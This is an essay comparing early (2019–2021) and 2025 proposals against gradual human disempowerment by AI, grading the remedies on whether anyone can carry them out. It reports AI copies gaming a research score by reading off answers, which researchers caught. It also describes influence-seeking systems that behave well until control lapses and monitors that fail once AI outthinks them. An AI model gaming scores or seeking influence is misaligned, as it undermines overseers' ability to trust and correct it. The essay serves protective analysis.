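# Countermeasures to gradual disempowerment by AI: the proposals of 2019–2021 and of 2025 compared

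## The risk, and how to tell whether a remedy can be carried out

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of people's ability to steer the economy, the state and culture as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their roles. Firms, ministries and households hand work and decisions to AI one at a time, mostly for sensible reasons, until people have little say left. This can happen without a hostile system outwitting its makers and seizing power, as in the better-known picture of AI catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that it could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction, since people need a good deal of land, energy and food, and would no longer have the power to claim them.

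Other writers had described much the same danger between 2019 and 2021, and some had suggested remedies. Anyone who has to carry out a remedy, or decide whether to fund one, will want to know whether the 2025 proposals specify more actions than the earlier ones or mostly name a goal.

### Why institutions serve people, and how AI could change that

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments today serve people tolerably well, and ask why. They use "alignment" to mean how well a system, whether an AI or a whole society, gives people what they want. Part of their answer is explicit alignment, in which people deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. For example, bus drivers might stop work until the company fixes the rota.

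The rest of the answer is implicit alignment, meaning that institutions serve people because they need people's work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee, which people can get without campaigning for it. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they earn one too. Most economic activity both depends on people's work and serves their needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and labour's share of national output has stayed near 60% for over a century.

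States depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to run schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order. People have bargaining power because they can withhold labour, taxes, votes and military service, and a state that needs less from its citizens tends to listen to them less. Kulveit's standard example is the oil state. He told CBS News in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) that such states are typically authoritarian because they can do without most of their citizens' taxes. The analogy is only suggestive, because oil states still employ human soldiers and clerks. They show what happens when one form of dependence weakens, and nobody has yet observed a state that has lost every form.

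AI weakens both kinds of alignment at once. A strike loses its force if software can quickly take over the strikers' work. A government funded by AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into more complex work, but AI may compete for that work too.

Competition can lead people to give up control to AI even when nobody behaves badly. CBS News gives the example of an invented firm, Hammer Co., whose owner has known her workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper. Most customers just want the cheapest hammer, so she has to do the same or go out of business. The key step is delegation, which means giving an AI system the power to make or carry out a decision that a person made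 before. Firms that are slow to delegate lose business to their competitors. Kulveit and colleagues add that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while AI labour has few equivalents. They also point out that people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes it easier for the machines to take them, and that this can begin well before any machine can do the job well enough.

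The argument is slightly different for culture. Harmful ideas have always needed living followers, so a movement that ruined its own members eventually ran short of them. Once AI systems write, select and pass on a large share of what circulates, an idea can spread without doing its human followers any good.

None of this requires an AI system to malfunction. Much AI safety research aims for intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what the person or organisation it works for wants. The hammer robots already do that. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

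They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than now, while their share of influence shrinks. A family might live well on a state payment and a few shares, although no employer needs its work and no government depends on its taxes. This kind is easy to miss because growth figures would look excellent throughout. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy. The same family might be unable to heat its flat because automated firms have bid up the price of energy, even though films and chat companions cost almost nothing.

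The economy, the state and culture depend on each other, so a remedy for one can mean relying more on another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it protects household budgets, but citizens then depend on the state for their living just when the state has stopped depending on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution moves the problem from the market to the government, which then has to be trustworthy for some reason other than needing its citizens' taxes. They do not conclude that redistribution is a mistake.

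One reader who commented on the LessWrong post of *Gradual Disempowerment* agreed that society's alignment rests on human labour and cognition, but thought power was more likely to become concentrated in a few people or in plainly misaligned AI systems than to slip away from humanity as a whole. This difference affects which remedies would help. A rule that a human must sign every large decision helps against a drift towards machines, but it does very little for the public if the same dozen people sign everything.

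A more basic doubt is whether humanity steers the world even now. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay that began as a Harvard lecture, grants that nobody controls world affairs from the top, but argues that humans collectively still have no serious rival for control over resources. That seems right, so a remedy should be judged by whether it preserves the influence people have now, even if it doesn't give them a control over history that they never had.

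### Four groups of remedies, and no plan

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible responses into four groups, and think a robust response needs progress in all of them.

- Measure the problem: build indicators of how much influence people still have over the economy, the state and culture, so that a decline shows before it is complete.
- Limit AI influence: use laws, taxes and social norms to keep certain decisions and assets in human hands.
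- Strengthen human influence: improve democratic procedures and give people new tools, among them AI representatives, which are AI systems that negotiate, vote or argue on behalf of one person or group.
- Align the whole system: find out through basic research how a society of people, institutions and AI systems could go on serving human interests, which the authors also call "ecosystem alignment".

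Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues stress in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they say there is no compelling picture of highly capable AI inside a society that people still influence. But they believe it is currently possible to intervene. A peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Its abstract ends with the need for research and governance aimed at this particular risk.

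Outside readers did not fill the gap. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the paper but knew of no good proposed solutions and called all the known options horrible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the concept still needs exploratory research and a formal definition, even for military systems alone. *The Silent Consensus* makes the same complaint as the 2025 paper, that technologists have many positive visions for machines but hardly any for institutions.

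Useful work may be possible even without an overall plan. A statistics office or a legislature might be able to start on some of the proposals under the four headings with the powers it already has, while others may be only wishes. The paper mostly lists them side by side, so somebody has to work out which are which.

### Which texts stand for the early period

The early period begins with Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (March 2019), a short essay in which society gets ever better at hitting proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure, but loses hold of the goals themselves. One of its examples is reported crime as a proxy for actual crime. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote the next three texts, the first with David Krueger. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is a long research agenda that sets out 29 directions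 for technical work. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020) scores existing fields by how much they might help. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021) describes automated companies that trade among themselves until people can no longer stop them. Multipolar failure is a catastrophe that many competing firms, states and AI systems produce together, with no single one responsible. A robust agent-agnostic process is Critch's term for a process, such as competition, that continues no matter which actors carry out its steps.

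The label "2019" is loose, since only Christiano's essay dates from that year. The ideas are older. Christiano says that none of his concerns are novel, and Critch and Krueger trace the idea of a machine economy that could do without people back to Alan Turing in 1951. The early and late texts don't come from separate camps either. Krueger co-wrote both the 2020 agenda and the 2025 paper, so the comparison is partly between his own earlier and later work.

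The early writers' best-known posts set out to describe problems, so reading only those posts can make the writers look unhelpful. Near the top of his post, in a passage headed "Problems before solutions", Critch wrote that people should not have to wait for convincing solutions before they acknowledge a problem, and that he did think these problems were tractable. *What failure looks like* covers what happens if work on intent alignment fails. Paul Christiano, who wrote it, was employed to do that work at the time. Asya Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, introduced him as a member of OpenAI's safety team who was relatively hopeful about how advanced AI would go.

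A fair comparison therefore counts the research agendas as well as the stories. For 2019–2021, it should include Critch and Krueger's 29 directions, Critch's scores, and probably *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an agenda for AI that helps people and machines cooperate. It should also include the follow-up work to the 2025 paper, which spends fewer than three of its nineteen pages on remedies.

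The agendas also show that "actionable" can mean different things to different readers. Under the heading "Actionability", Critch and Krueger listed examples of existing studies that researchers could build on in each research direction. These are useful to a doctoral student choosing a topic, but they give a regulator or a company board nothing to act on immediately. Critch saw a link between research and regulation, since he hoped that computer scientists would work out techniques before governments asked for them. But even if a technique could one day make a rule feasible, more work would be needed to produce the rule itself.

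### Five questions and four grades

A stricter test treats each remedy as a job and asks five questions about it.

1. Who acts? The answer has to be a body that exists or that someone could set up, such as a tax authority or a standards committee. "Society" will not do.
2. What do they do? There should be a first step that the body could take with the powers and tools it has.
3. What shows that they have done it? An outsider should be able to check.
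4. What does it cost, and how do people evade it?
5. Does it work if others do not follow?

The last two come almost directly from Kulveit and colleagues' worries. They point out that limits on AI will often mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the harder people will try to get around the limit. They also fear that if some countries limit AI alone, the strongest economies will be in the states where people have the least power.

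A familiar remedy shows how the test works. Suppose a city requires landlords to fit a smoke alarm on every floor of a rented house. The landlord is responsible for acting, and a city inspector enforces the rule. The landlord buys the alarm, screws it to the ceiling and tests it. The inspector can press the button and hear whether it works. The cost is small, and the usual evasion is that a tenant takes out the battery because cooking sets off the alarm. The rule does very well on the fifth question, because an alarm wakes the people in its own house whatever the neighbours do.

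Now suppose the owner of Hammer Co. promises that people will go on making all of the firm's decisions. She can answer the first three questions about as easily as the landlord. But she has no good answer to the fifth, because a rival that makes no such promise can undercut her within the year. Many remedies for gradual disempowerment seem likely to have trouble with the same question, so a clear actor and a clear first step are not enough to make a remedy practical.

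The answers lead to one of four grades, which smoke alarms can illustrate. "Nobody should die in a house fire" is only an aim, because it describes a good outcome but no step towards it. A proposal to invent a cheap sensor that can distinguish smoke from steam needs research first, because people can begin work but the sensor does not exist yet. Once shops sell the sensor and the city has the power to require it, the remedy is ready to adopt. It is in use when landlords are fitting alarms and inspectors are checking them outside any trial. If a proposal combines several jobs, each gets its own grade.

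The grades measure whether someone can carry out a remedy, not whether it does any good. An inspector who counts smoke alarms is relying on a proxy, since a city could reach a perfect count even if half the alarms had no batteries. For most remedies against gradual disempowerment, the evidence of benefit is weaker than it is for smoke alarms, so a high grade should offer only limited reassurance. Each later section ends by applying the five questions to its remedies and grading them.

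## What Christiano's 2019 account offered as remedies

Paul Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* to describe a catastrophe, and he mentions remedies only here and there, often in half a sentence. There are seven on a generous count, and he treats one of them, solving intent alignment, as the real solution. He expects the other six to work only for a while or to require more sacrifice than most people would accept.

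### The two failures

In Part I, Christiano expects machine learning to push society towards goals that are easy to measure, because it is very good at trial and error. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but helping Bob decide whether he should vote for her is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable firms, while advisers persuaded them that their money was changing the world. People really would get richer for a while, and there might never be a point when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

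Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Developers train a system by keeping whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will also score well, because doing so leads people to trust it with more. Such systems might be useful and polite for years. Once society could no longer recover from many of them failing together, they would have less reason to keep behaving well, and a war or a cyberattack might set off a cascade of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give orders that have no effect.

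Part I of *What failure looks like* is the closer match to gradual disempowerment. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers came away thinking the story involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had not made the end state clear, but he thought the last chance to act came much earlier, before any army was out of control. The remedies therefore have to work while most metrics still look good.

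### Six remedies that Christiano does not trust

People can improve a proxy when they notice it has gone wrong, or forbid particular abuses as they turn up. Christiano thinks both would work for a time. Donald Hobson, another commenter on *What failure looks like*, imagined a system that is told to reduce reported crime and does so by making the report form longer. People quickly notice and correct it. Hobson found this fairly reassuring, because the system would have to go through many corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed, and public failures would make people slower to deploy such systems.

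Christiano is more pessimistic about the same sort of repair. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), he compared an AI system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. If the employee fools the boss for a week, the boss can start judging the work over a month. That fixes every problem the boss has seen so far, but not those that take longer than a month to appear. In the 2019 essay, the repairs eventually become too complicated for people, who hand them over to AI systems that are also pursuing something easy to measure. Large attempts at reform then meet resistance from the many systems whose scores would suffer.

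States could also slow the adoption of AI. Christiano gives this option one sentence, predicting that such states would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, gave an example in his comment on *What failure looks like*. Some countries might forbid AI-run companies to merge, while others allowed mergers to gain a competitive advantage, until one AI controlled a whole economy. Hammer Co. faced the same competitive pressure from its competitor's robots.

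Christiano considers "immune systems", his name for any attempt to detect and suppress influence-seeking systems. For example, a bank might watch for trading software that moves money without authorization. This works only while the people watching understand more than the software does. If the bank gives more responsibility to software that seems straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get responsibility. Once AI systems can outthink people, the bank needs other AI systems to monitor them, and those might also seek influence.

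Some commenters were more hopeful. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. Wei Dai replied that in China's warlord era, many military commanders broke away at about the same time without much coordination. Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in his comment on *What failure looks like* that seeking influence might take more computation than just doing the job. If so, developers could suppress some influence-seeking by making systems use less computation, though he did not know whether this would keep working at larger scales.

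Developers could also avoid end-to-end optimisation, which means training a whole system at once on its final results instead of building it from parts that people understand. Christiano thinks avoiding it may help prevent influence-seeking, but that if influence-seeking arises anyway, a complicated economy of many systems just gives it more places to spread.

The last remedy is a large, deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines, and Christiano says only that it might be very expensive. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, illustrates the expense. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, countries would probably save money by closing most of their medical and law schools, and people could not then take the work back. To keep that option, a country would have to go on training doctors and lawyers it does not currently need.

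### Would institutions respond in time?

Christiano expected people to understand the danger in general terms without knowing how large it was. That makes an expensive response hard to justify before a clear warning. Institutions that are good at fixing small failures may also never have a medium-sized one to learn from.

Shulman thought a world only partly under human control would not last. If people had fairly well aligned AI, he wrote in a comment on *What failure looks like*, they would immediately use it to make better aligned AI and to fix problems such as social media feeds tuned for clicks. If they had lost the power to do that, they would then lose nearly all control. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, somewhat expected people to solve Part I by default, because they could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Part I was already happening and that people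 had little ability left to pursue anything they could not measure quickly.

None of them offered much evidence. Clarke went looking for some in history, with five obstacles in mind that could stop institutions from correcting course:

- each firm or government gains in the short run by carrying on;
- people who profit from the systems lobby against regulation;
- there is real doubt about whether anything is wrong;
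- society comes to depend on the systems and loses the skills to replace them;
- the AI systems themselves oppose the change.

He found some of these in climate change and in the spread of farming, but the closest match was the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for goods such as guns and metal tools. Each tribe was better off trading, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in wars against tribes that had them. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. They later turned to confiscation and war.

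Clarke calls these precedents far from decisive. He chose cases where correction failed or came too late and left the search for successes to later work, so these cases show that institutions can fail in this way but give little evidence of how often they do.

He also suggested setting up institutions likely to respond well to warning shots. A clear, reputable literature describing the early signs in advance would help. Christiano made the related point to Filan that society has a reasonable chance of dealing with a risk if somebody can say exactly what to do about it. If people are only asked to worry and perhaps stop, everyone can answer that someone else will carry on and do it worse.

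### Keeping a share by copying what works

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (September 2019), Christiano describes how intent alignment could protect people's influence even if some AI systems were not aligned. He starts with a world where people control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI, and people keep their 99%. Christiano credits this reasoning to the researcher Jessica Taylor.

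The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them similar influence. "Stealing" means copying. If an unaligned AI gets rich by buying land near cheap electricity, an aligned AI can buy similar land and pay the profits to the AI's owner. The people's influence has to be flexible, as money is, because they don't yet know what they will want in the long run.

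Even if people start with nearly all assets, they can lose their majority if their assets grow more slowly than the rest. Suppose human-controlled assets start at 99 units and grow by 20% a year, while the remaining 1 unit grows by 30%. After *t* years, people have 99 × 1.2^*t* units and the rest is worth 1.3^*t*. The two are equal when (1.3/1.2)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.3/1.2), or about 57 years.

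| Year | Human share if the rest grows faster (20% against 30%) | Human share with equal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 99% |
| 40 | 80% | 99% |
| 57 | 51% | 99% |
| 80 | 14% | 99% |

By year 57, people's assets are more than 30,000 times as large as at the start, so people would be disempowered relative to the rest even as they grew far richer. How long this takes depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the rest grew by 21% instead of 30%, people would stay ahead for more than 550 years.

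For the growth rates to match, aligned AI has to be about as capable and as cheap to run as unaligned AI. Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks a failure of alignment is the most important. People also have to reinvest as much as the unaligned systems do. Suppose both sides earn 30% a year, and people spend a third of their return on food, houses and holidays. Their assets then grow by 20%, and they follow the losing column of the table even though all their AI systems are aligned. They can avoid this only if their spending grows more slowly than their wealth.

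People must also let their AI systems plan far ahead. Wei Dai doubted that an AI could defer to its user's wishes and still compete. He compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is getting the better position, but can only respond by letting their own program choose every move. Christiano replied that the user's wish could be broad, such as making money and leaving the user in control of it. That answers part of the objection, but the user still has to be able to tell whether they are in control.

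Other conditions concern human weakness. People need clean air and working ecosystems, so an AI that needs neither could threaten them with an engineered plague. An AI could also persuade the owners of rival systems to want something else, without interfering with the systems themselves. And owners might give their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

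Christiano finds the assumption plausible enough to use as a default, although he says there is no clean argument for it. Twenty-three readers estimated the probability that it was a good enough approximation to act on, and their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99% of resources and did not fight each other would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would reach that position, because in the scenarios that worried him people deploy unaligned AI, which then takes most of the resources.

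The human share is also a total, so it is 99% whether eight billion people hold it or one person does. Someone who owns nothing and lives by working has no assets for an AI to grow. Even if the assumption holds perfectly, it does not replace the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect most people to lose. Clarke suspected in 2020 that Part I could happen even with a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, and Critch soon argued that aligning individual AI systems was not enough.

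### What has become of the technical work

Christiano's main technical proposal was iterated amplification, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as building a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier subquestions. In a related method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. For example, a minister who cannot check every page of an AI-written budget might still be able to settle a dispute about whether it counts one tax twice. Researchers now group such methods under scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better at the task than their supervisors.

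Debate helps people somewhat. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked human judges to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, then showed them a debate and asked again. They arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy after the debate was only 7.6 percentage points above chance.

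Replacing the human judges with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall might be chance. This is a problem for automated immune systems, which would need AI judges. In a 2025 study of four games, cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did better than the other methods tested, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

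AI systems have begun to do some of this research themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weak one as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies reached 0.97 after five further days, for about $18,000. However, the copies' best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some copies also tried to game the score, for example by running code to read off the answer they were supposed to predict. The human researchers caught and disqualified these attempts.

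A developer would also need an argument that debate makes a system safe before relying on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines such an argument for low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does great harm. The argument depends on several further assumptions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

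### Grading the remedies

The table lists answers to the five questions for the seven remedies, the copying strategy and Clarke's suggestion. Where Christiano named no actor or first step, it lists the most obvious one, but the grade is for the remedy as he stated it.

| Remedy | Who acts, and first step | What shows it done | Cost and evasion | If others do not follow | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
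| Solve intent alignment | AI developers test oversight methods on current models | Experiments show progress; no agreed test for systems more capable than their testers | Costly research; a system may only look aligned | Protects the developer's users, if at all | Needs research first |
| Copy successful strategies | Owners let aligned AI manage their assets | Human share of assets holds steady | Less spending now; threats and persuasion | Built for this case, but only for people with assets | Needs research first |
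| Improve proxies | Any body that uses one checks it against a second source | An outsider repeats the check | Cheap at first; systems learn to game the new measure | Works within one institution | Ready to adopt |
| Ad-hoc restrictions | A regulator forbids a known abuse | Depends on the rule | Systems find an abuse the rule does not cover | Depends on the rule | Only an aim |
| Immune systems | Developers and large users build monitors | Monitors catch planted faults | Systems that outthink the monitor | Protects one organisation for a while | Needs research first |
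| Avoid end-to-end optimisation | Developers build from parts they understand | Outside experts can explain each part | Probably weaker products | Competitors may win the customers | Needs research first |
| States apply the brakes | A government, with no stated first step | Unclear | Lost growth and military strength | Fails | Only an aim |
| Depend less on brittle machines | A hospital or army practises working without its software | An observed drill | Staff and training that look wasteful | Works locally, but costs more than competitors pay | Only an aim |
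| Prepare for warning shots (Clarke) | A regulator publishes a list of early signs and who must respond | The list exists and staff rehearse it | Cheap; officials may explain a sign away | Useful at home, weaker against a worldwide problem | Ready to adopt |

Improving proxies gets a high grade because a police force could start now by comparing its crime figures with interviews of victims. The benefit may be temporary, since Christiano expects this remedy to work well only until people can no longer follow what the systems are doing. Intent alignment gets a lower grade because he needs a form that works for systems more capable than the people checking them, and no such form exists yet. Developers already train AI systems on human feedback, but the feedback is only as good as people's ability to judge the work.

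## What Critch and others proposed in 2020 and 2021

Christiano hoped people could keep their influence if their AI systems did what those people wanted. Andrew Critch doubted this would be enough, because firms and states can each get what they ask for and still together ruin everyone. Most of the remedies he proposed or endorsed therefore concern how firms, states and AI systems deal with one another.

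### The Production Web

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly. Companies that don't do the same fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with each other in materials, property, construction and electricity. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and the companies are hard to challenge in court because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for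 their basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies then use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch calls this network of companies the Production Web and tells several versions of its story. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. All the versions end the same way, which is what he means by a robust agent-agnostic process. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes no difference who walks in front.

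Critch thinks it may be easier to change the course of automation across many companies than to change one company or AI system, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member not to go with them. If a regulator closed the most automated company, or a developer perfected one AI system, a competitor could take over its role, because the competitive pressure to produce would remain.

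He names two kinds of intervention and thinks both are probably necessary. One is to make sure all the actors have strong preferences against pushing people aside or wiping them out. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a "tolerable level" and introduce demonstrably more cooperative ways of doing business.

Neither proposal includes practical steps that anyone could take immediately. Critch says more work is needed to define a tolerable level in each industry, and to find out what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative. For hammers, a tolerable level might mean that the owner of Hammer Co. could keep her workers for another five years without going bankrupt, but somebody would have to choose that number and enforce it, and Critch deliberately left such details out.

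### Would aligned AI be enough?

Christiano replied in the comments by asking when automated firms would start using their resources against their shareholders, if every firm does what its shareholders want. Shareholders want to stay alive, he argued, so an aligned firm should work as hard to secure food and oxygen as it does to secure electricity. Its automated chief executive should also explain the danger to the board.

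Over a long exchange, Critch gave an answer that comes down to five steps.

1. A firm gains an advantage if its automated chief executive can act without waiting for the board.
2. Each board therefore holds fewer check-ins, even if the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely.
3. All the boards would prefer everyone to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may get in the way.
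4. Organisations that care only about growth gain on those that also care about people.
5. People lose control, although a board approved every step.

Christiano accepted that competition makes firms invest heavily, and that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining. But he denied that the software in step 2 was aligned. In his view, a system that keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of the problem alignment research is trying to solve.

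Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small defects add up. He had made a similar calculation in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. If AI systems carry out a million operations, any one of which could cause a disaster, each must be about 99.99994% safe on average for people to be even 55% sure of avoiding disaster. The arithmetic is right, but it applies to mistakes that nobody can undo, and a board that can notice and reverse a bad decision has much more room for error.

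Christiano and Critch disagree here partly over words, since both agree that the board ends up losing control. In practice, Christiano would try to fix the software, while Critch would try to fix the competition that makes boards stop checking it.

Step 4 depends on how much it costs to care about people. Christiano imagined an economy where the average owner saves 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy was 10,000 times as large. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by only about 31%. Taxes usually move more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little. The human share shrank much faster in the strategy-stealing example, where people spent a third of their returns.

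Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he was worried about the early years. He described two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group inside A cares mostly about efficiency and makes A more productive, so B copies it to keep up. Each change is too small to alarm the leaders of either culture. Christiano asked why the efficient group would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. He also wanted an example of American and Chinese manufacturers cooperating better than their governments do. A firm that gives its know-how to a foreign competitor normally loses by doing so. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other lower prices. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why they would bargain better than governments, and step 4 is still the weakest part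 of his argument.

Carl Shulman challenged step 3, pointing out that a handful of governments control most of the world's economic and military power. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of a world total of about $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. Very capable, honest AI advisers would warn these governments that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including their leaders. The governments could then force a slowdown, much as they have avoided nuclear war. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century, compared with about 3% for a takeover by a single power. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he thought they probably wouldn't.

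Christiano had made the related point, under the 2020 post, that if developers can align an AI system with one person, organisations can use the same techniques, and AI systems that represent individuals can take part in markets and democracies. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power does not make a society healthier. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, meaning that outsiders can see how they work and whether they treat people fairly.

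The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* reaches the same conclusion as Critch without needing to answer Christiano's question. Kulveit and colleagues can grant that an automated firm serves its shareholders perfectly and an automated ministry serves its minister, because people who own no shares and whose work nobody needs would still have very little influence.

Shulman's argument is also the objection to the 2025 paper that is hardest to answer. People have votes, property and laws today. If intent-aligned AI advisers honestly warned them that they were about to lose their influence, they could use it while they still had it, for example by taxing automated firms or giving every citizen shares in them. This is fairly convincing as a reason to expect that people would prevent extinction, because the leaders would die too. It is less convincing for disempowerment, because the ministers and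 large shareholders with the power to act on the warning might benefit greatly from disempowerment and so might not want to prevent it.

Funders do not have to settle the whole dispute to decide what to fund. Rohin Shah, who summarised the dispute for a newsletter, thought the catastrophe required failures of both alignment and coordination, so fixing either would make it much less plausible. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought that which of the two they found interesting mattered more. Critch enthusiastically agreed that interest mattered more.

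### Work for researchers

ARCHES, the 2020 research agenda, sorts its 29 directions by how many people and how many AI systems are involved. Most safety research at the time dealt with one person and one system. Critch and Krueger expected the one-person, one-system situation to end quickly because, once a powerful system worked well for one owner, other people would want a share in controlling it, its makers would want to sell copies, and competitors would try to build their own.

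They were unsure whether ordinary politics could cope with this. They found some reason for optimism in the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexample was the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices. They concluded it would be wise to prepare technical solutions in advance.

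Critch and Krueger also describe a machine economy that no longer needs people, and say that avoiding it will require ways to keep people economically relevant. Their last research direction, "human-compatible equilibria", is the closest to this problem and means finding roles where nobody gains much by replacing a person with a machine. They illustrate the difficulty with Alice, a business owner who writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire specialists to climb the search rankings, so she hires a firm to design her blog, then to choose the headlines, and finally to write every post.

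To study this mathematically, researchers can start with a game in which each of two players submits a computer program to play on their behalf. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player wants to replace their own after seeing the other's. The equilibrium is human-compatible if one of the programs is a very good prediction of how a real person would play against the other. A game that rewards only players who pass an "Are you human?" check has such an equilibrium, but this solution is trivial, and Critch and Krueger wanted to know whether there are others.

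People are at a disadvantage in such games because they are slow, may make worse decisions, and cannot let others inspect their minds. Critch showed in 2019 that programs able to prove things about each other's code can cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. People have no code to show, so the agenda's next step is to test whether programs can cooperate with cognitive science models of people. A doctoral student could start on this, but even if the work succeeded completely, Alice would still need a business where the result applied.

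Other directions give institutions more to do. Critch and Krueger suggest that regulators identify how much computing power, data or bandwidth would let a developer build a dangerously powerful system, and require registration and audits above that level. American farms already face extra environmental rules once they store more than a certain amount of fuel. Developers could avoid such a rule by staying just below the threshold, so Critch and Krueger advise setting it with this in mind. The European Union later adopted a threshold of this kind in its AI Act of 2024, which puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. This helps outsiders see what the largest developers are doing, but it would not cover Hammer Co. handing its decisions to a small, cheap model.

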